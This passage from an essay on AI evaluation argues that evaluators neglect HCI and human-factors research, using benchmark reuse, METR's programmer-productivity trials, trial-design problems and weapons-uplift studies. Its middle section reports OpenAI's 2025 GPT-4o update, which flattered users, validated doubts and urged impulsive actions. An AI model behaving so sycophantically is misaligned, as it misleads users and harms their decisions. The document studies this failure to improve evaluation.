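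Benchmarks can also lose validity when researchers reuse them for new purposes. Rauh and colleagues give the example of Winogender and Winobias, which test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on occupational stereotypes. Developers later used them as general tests of social bias in language models, and then borrowed the idea for image generators. A model could do well on them and still be biased about age, religion or disability. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity, 23% measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders.

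Comparisons between models and people have a similar weakness. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that these comparisons mean little unless researchers collect human scores more carefully and report how they did so, and they provide a checklist for this. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment on scalable oversight, the model alone beat participants working alone on the exam questions but scored far below experts. Someone could therefore truthfully report that the model was better or worse than people, depending on which people it was compared with. HCI researchers usually have to decide who a system's users are before they test it, which would have made the choice of comparison group harder to overlook.

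### A chatbot update that users liked

The best-documented failure involved plenty of human data. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong with a model update that increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

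Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test comparing a small number of users who received the new version with other users, and those who received it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy or set up a specific test for it. The company chose to release the update on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

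OpenAI's A/B test was an experiment on real users under realistic conditions, but it measured their approval. If people like both good advice and flattery, their approval doesn't show whether a model has become more helpful or more flattering. Testing ten times as many users would have measured approval more precisely without solving this problem.

The company should have been suspicious of approval ratings, given Fogg and Nass's experiment on flattery and Buçinca and colleagues' evidence that people can like an AI without using it well. An HCI team would probably have interviewed the uneasy testers about particular conversations and then checked how often the new version agreed with users who were mistaken. It might also have measured what people did with the advice, as Cheng and colleagues did a year later.

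But alignment researchers had already given a more direct warning in 2023, when Sharma and colleagues reported sycophancy in chatbots, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But it had not built its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, into its release process. OpenAI didn't need HCI research to learn about sycophancy, but it failed to turn what it knew into a test that could stop a release.

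Expense is also a weak excuse here, because OpenAI already had the users and equipment to run an experiment. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let qualitative evidence block a release even when the numbers look good. This is one company's account of its own mistake, so it may omit commercial or organisational pressures that outsiders would have considered important.

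### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, an evaluation group that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, found another case in which people's opinions were misleading. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial of how AI tools affected experienced open-source programmers. According to the summary in *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), the programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed that it had made them faster. A company that had only surveyed them would have wrongly concluded that AI sped them up.

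METR (2025) considered the programmers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The slowdown was measured in one group of experts working on code they already knew well, and the follow-up trial produced different results. The table combines figures from METR (2026) and Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn’t Moved*. A negative number means programmers finished sooner with AI.

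| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the follow-up include the possibility that AI still slowed people down. METR thinks AI probably sped people up more than these numbers suggest, because the trial lost many of the cases in which AI helped most. Participants could be required to do any given task without AI, and a growing number of programmers refused to take part on those terms. Dubach reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

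Suppose 100 tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI shortens 70 of them by 10% and the other 30 by 60%. The average saving is 25%. If programmers keep those 30 tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%, however carefully they time the work.

In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR concluded that recent models had probably begun to speed programmers up considerably, but that this kind of trial could no longer measure the effect reliably. The 19% slowdown came from a sound human study, but the result went out of date in about a year and no longer described current AI in 2026.

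Human factors researchers have long measured how well people perform with a system separately from what they think of it. Students in Skitka's flight simulator study underrated their automated aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions, while programmers in METR's study overrated theirs. Because surveys count as human studies, evaluators can respond to criticism by adding a questionnaire, but they may learn very little from it about what an AI system does for its users.

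### Would reading HCI research have helped?

Cost and rapid change explain much of the shortage of human studies, independently of the citation gap. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of "human uplift", which measure how much access to AI changes people's performance. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of which were randomised trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000 and the median was 110.

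One interviewee was interested in AI's effect on legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Another complained that reviewers ask why a study didn't test some other model, as if researchers could rerun it as easily as a benchmark. A human study needs new participants each time. *Studying People to Study AI* likewise found that time and money were the main barriers for a broader group of safety and ethics researchers.

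The model can also change during a study. While one team was planning a cybersecurity experiment, the model it had chosen began to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If the model changes halfway through a trial, some participants effectively receive a different treatment. People in the control group, who are supposed to work without AI, can easily open a chatbot in another window. Participants also nearly always know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how well they do.

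Paskov and colleagues sorted nine such problems by how far researchers had met them in earlier kinds of trial.

| Earlier experience | Problems |
|---|---|
| Familiar, and the usual remedies mostly work | Unrealistic or narrow tasks; recruiting the right people; poor documentation; applying results to other models and later dates |
| Familiar, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control condition; differences in skill with AI; contact between groups and cheating; participants' expectations |
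| Little precedent | The AI system changing during the study |

Eight of the nine problems have precedents in older fields, and for four of them the existing remedies are largely adequate. This classification rests on the researchers' own judgement, but it suggests that evaluators could have avoided some of these difficulties by learning from those fields. Some of the other suggestions are also simple, such as giving the control group laptops that block AI websites, or letting participants admit to cheating after the study without losing their pay.

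However, most of this experience isn't specific to HCI. Paskov and colleagues trace randomised trials to medicine and mention economics and HCI among the fields that have adopted them. An evaluator could learn how to choose a control group from any of the three. Half of the teams that Paskov and colleagues discussed also included social scientists, which gave many evaluators access to relevant expertise whether or not they cited HCI papers.

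Evaluators would not always have found a better study to copy in HCI research. The typical experiment in Berger and colleagues' review was a single session without feedback. An evaluator who copied it would have learned how people treat an unfamiliar system, which may be very different from how they use one after several months.

Companies and safety organisations have also run human experiments when they thought a risk depended on what people could do with a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of whether AI helps people with work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of these, OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic ran some of the others. A general unwillingness to experiment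 on people therefore can't be what kept developers from studying ordinary users.

Some of these trials were too small to be reassuring. One Anthropic trial from 2025 had eight participants, reported no statistical test and found no evidence that AI helped. In two groups of four, a difference has to be about 1.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.4 in two groups of 50. A trial with eight participants could therefore miss a large effect, which is a serious weakness when "no evidence" may count in favour of releasing a model. Researchers trained in HCI would probably have objected, as would those trained in medicine. The weapons trials measure whether AI makes people more capable, so they can't show whether people notice when AI is wrong, which is the question human factors and HCI research could help with most.

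Evaluators may be adopting experimental methods without engaging more with HCI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2026, offers 33 guidelines and says they draw on fields including software engineering, economics, the health sciences and psychology. That list omits HCI and human factors, although psychology covers much of what they would contribute to trial design. By contrast, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the difficulties of testing AI with people can be overcome, and it cites work on usability questionnaires and human-AI teams, including a paper from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting.

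The strongest evidence that the citation gap has harmed the evaluation of AI systems comes from particular experiments. Saunders and colleagues' study of model-written critiques, for example, does not cite research on automation bias and does not measure the flaws that the model overlooked. The first omission may explain the second, but the researchers might have read the older work and still decided that the extra analysis was not worth the effort.

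Nobody appears to have properly tested whether the divide has made AI evaluations worse. That would mean comparing evaluations by teams with and without HCI or human factors researchers to see which better predicted what happened to users after release. In explainable AI, the few papers that cited Miller and colleagues' criticism included human tests about as often as those that didn't.
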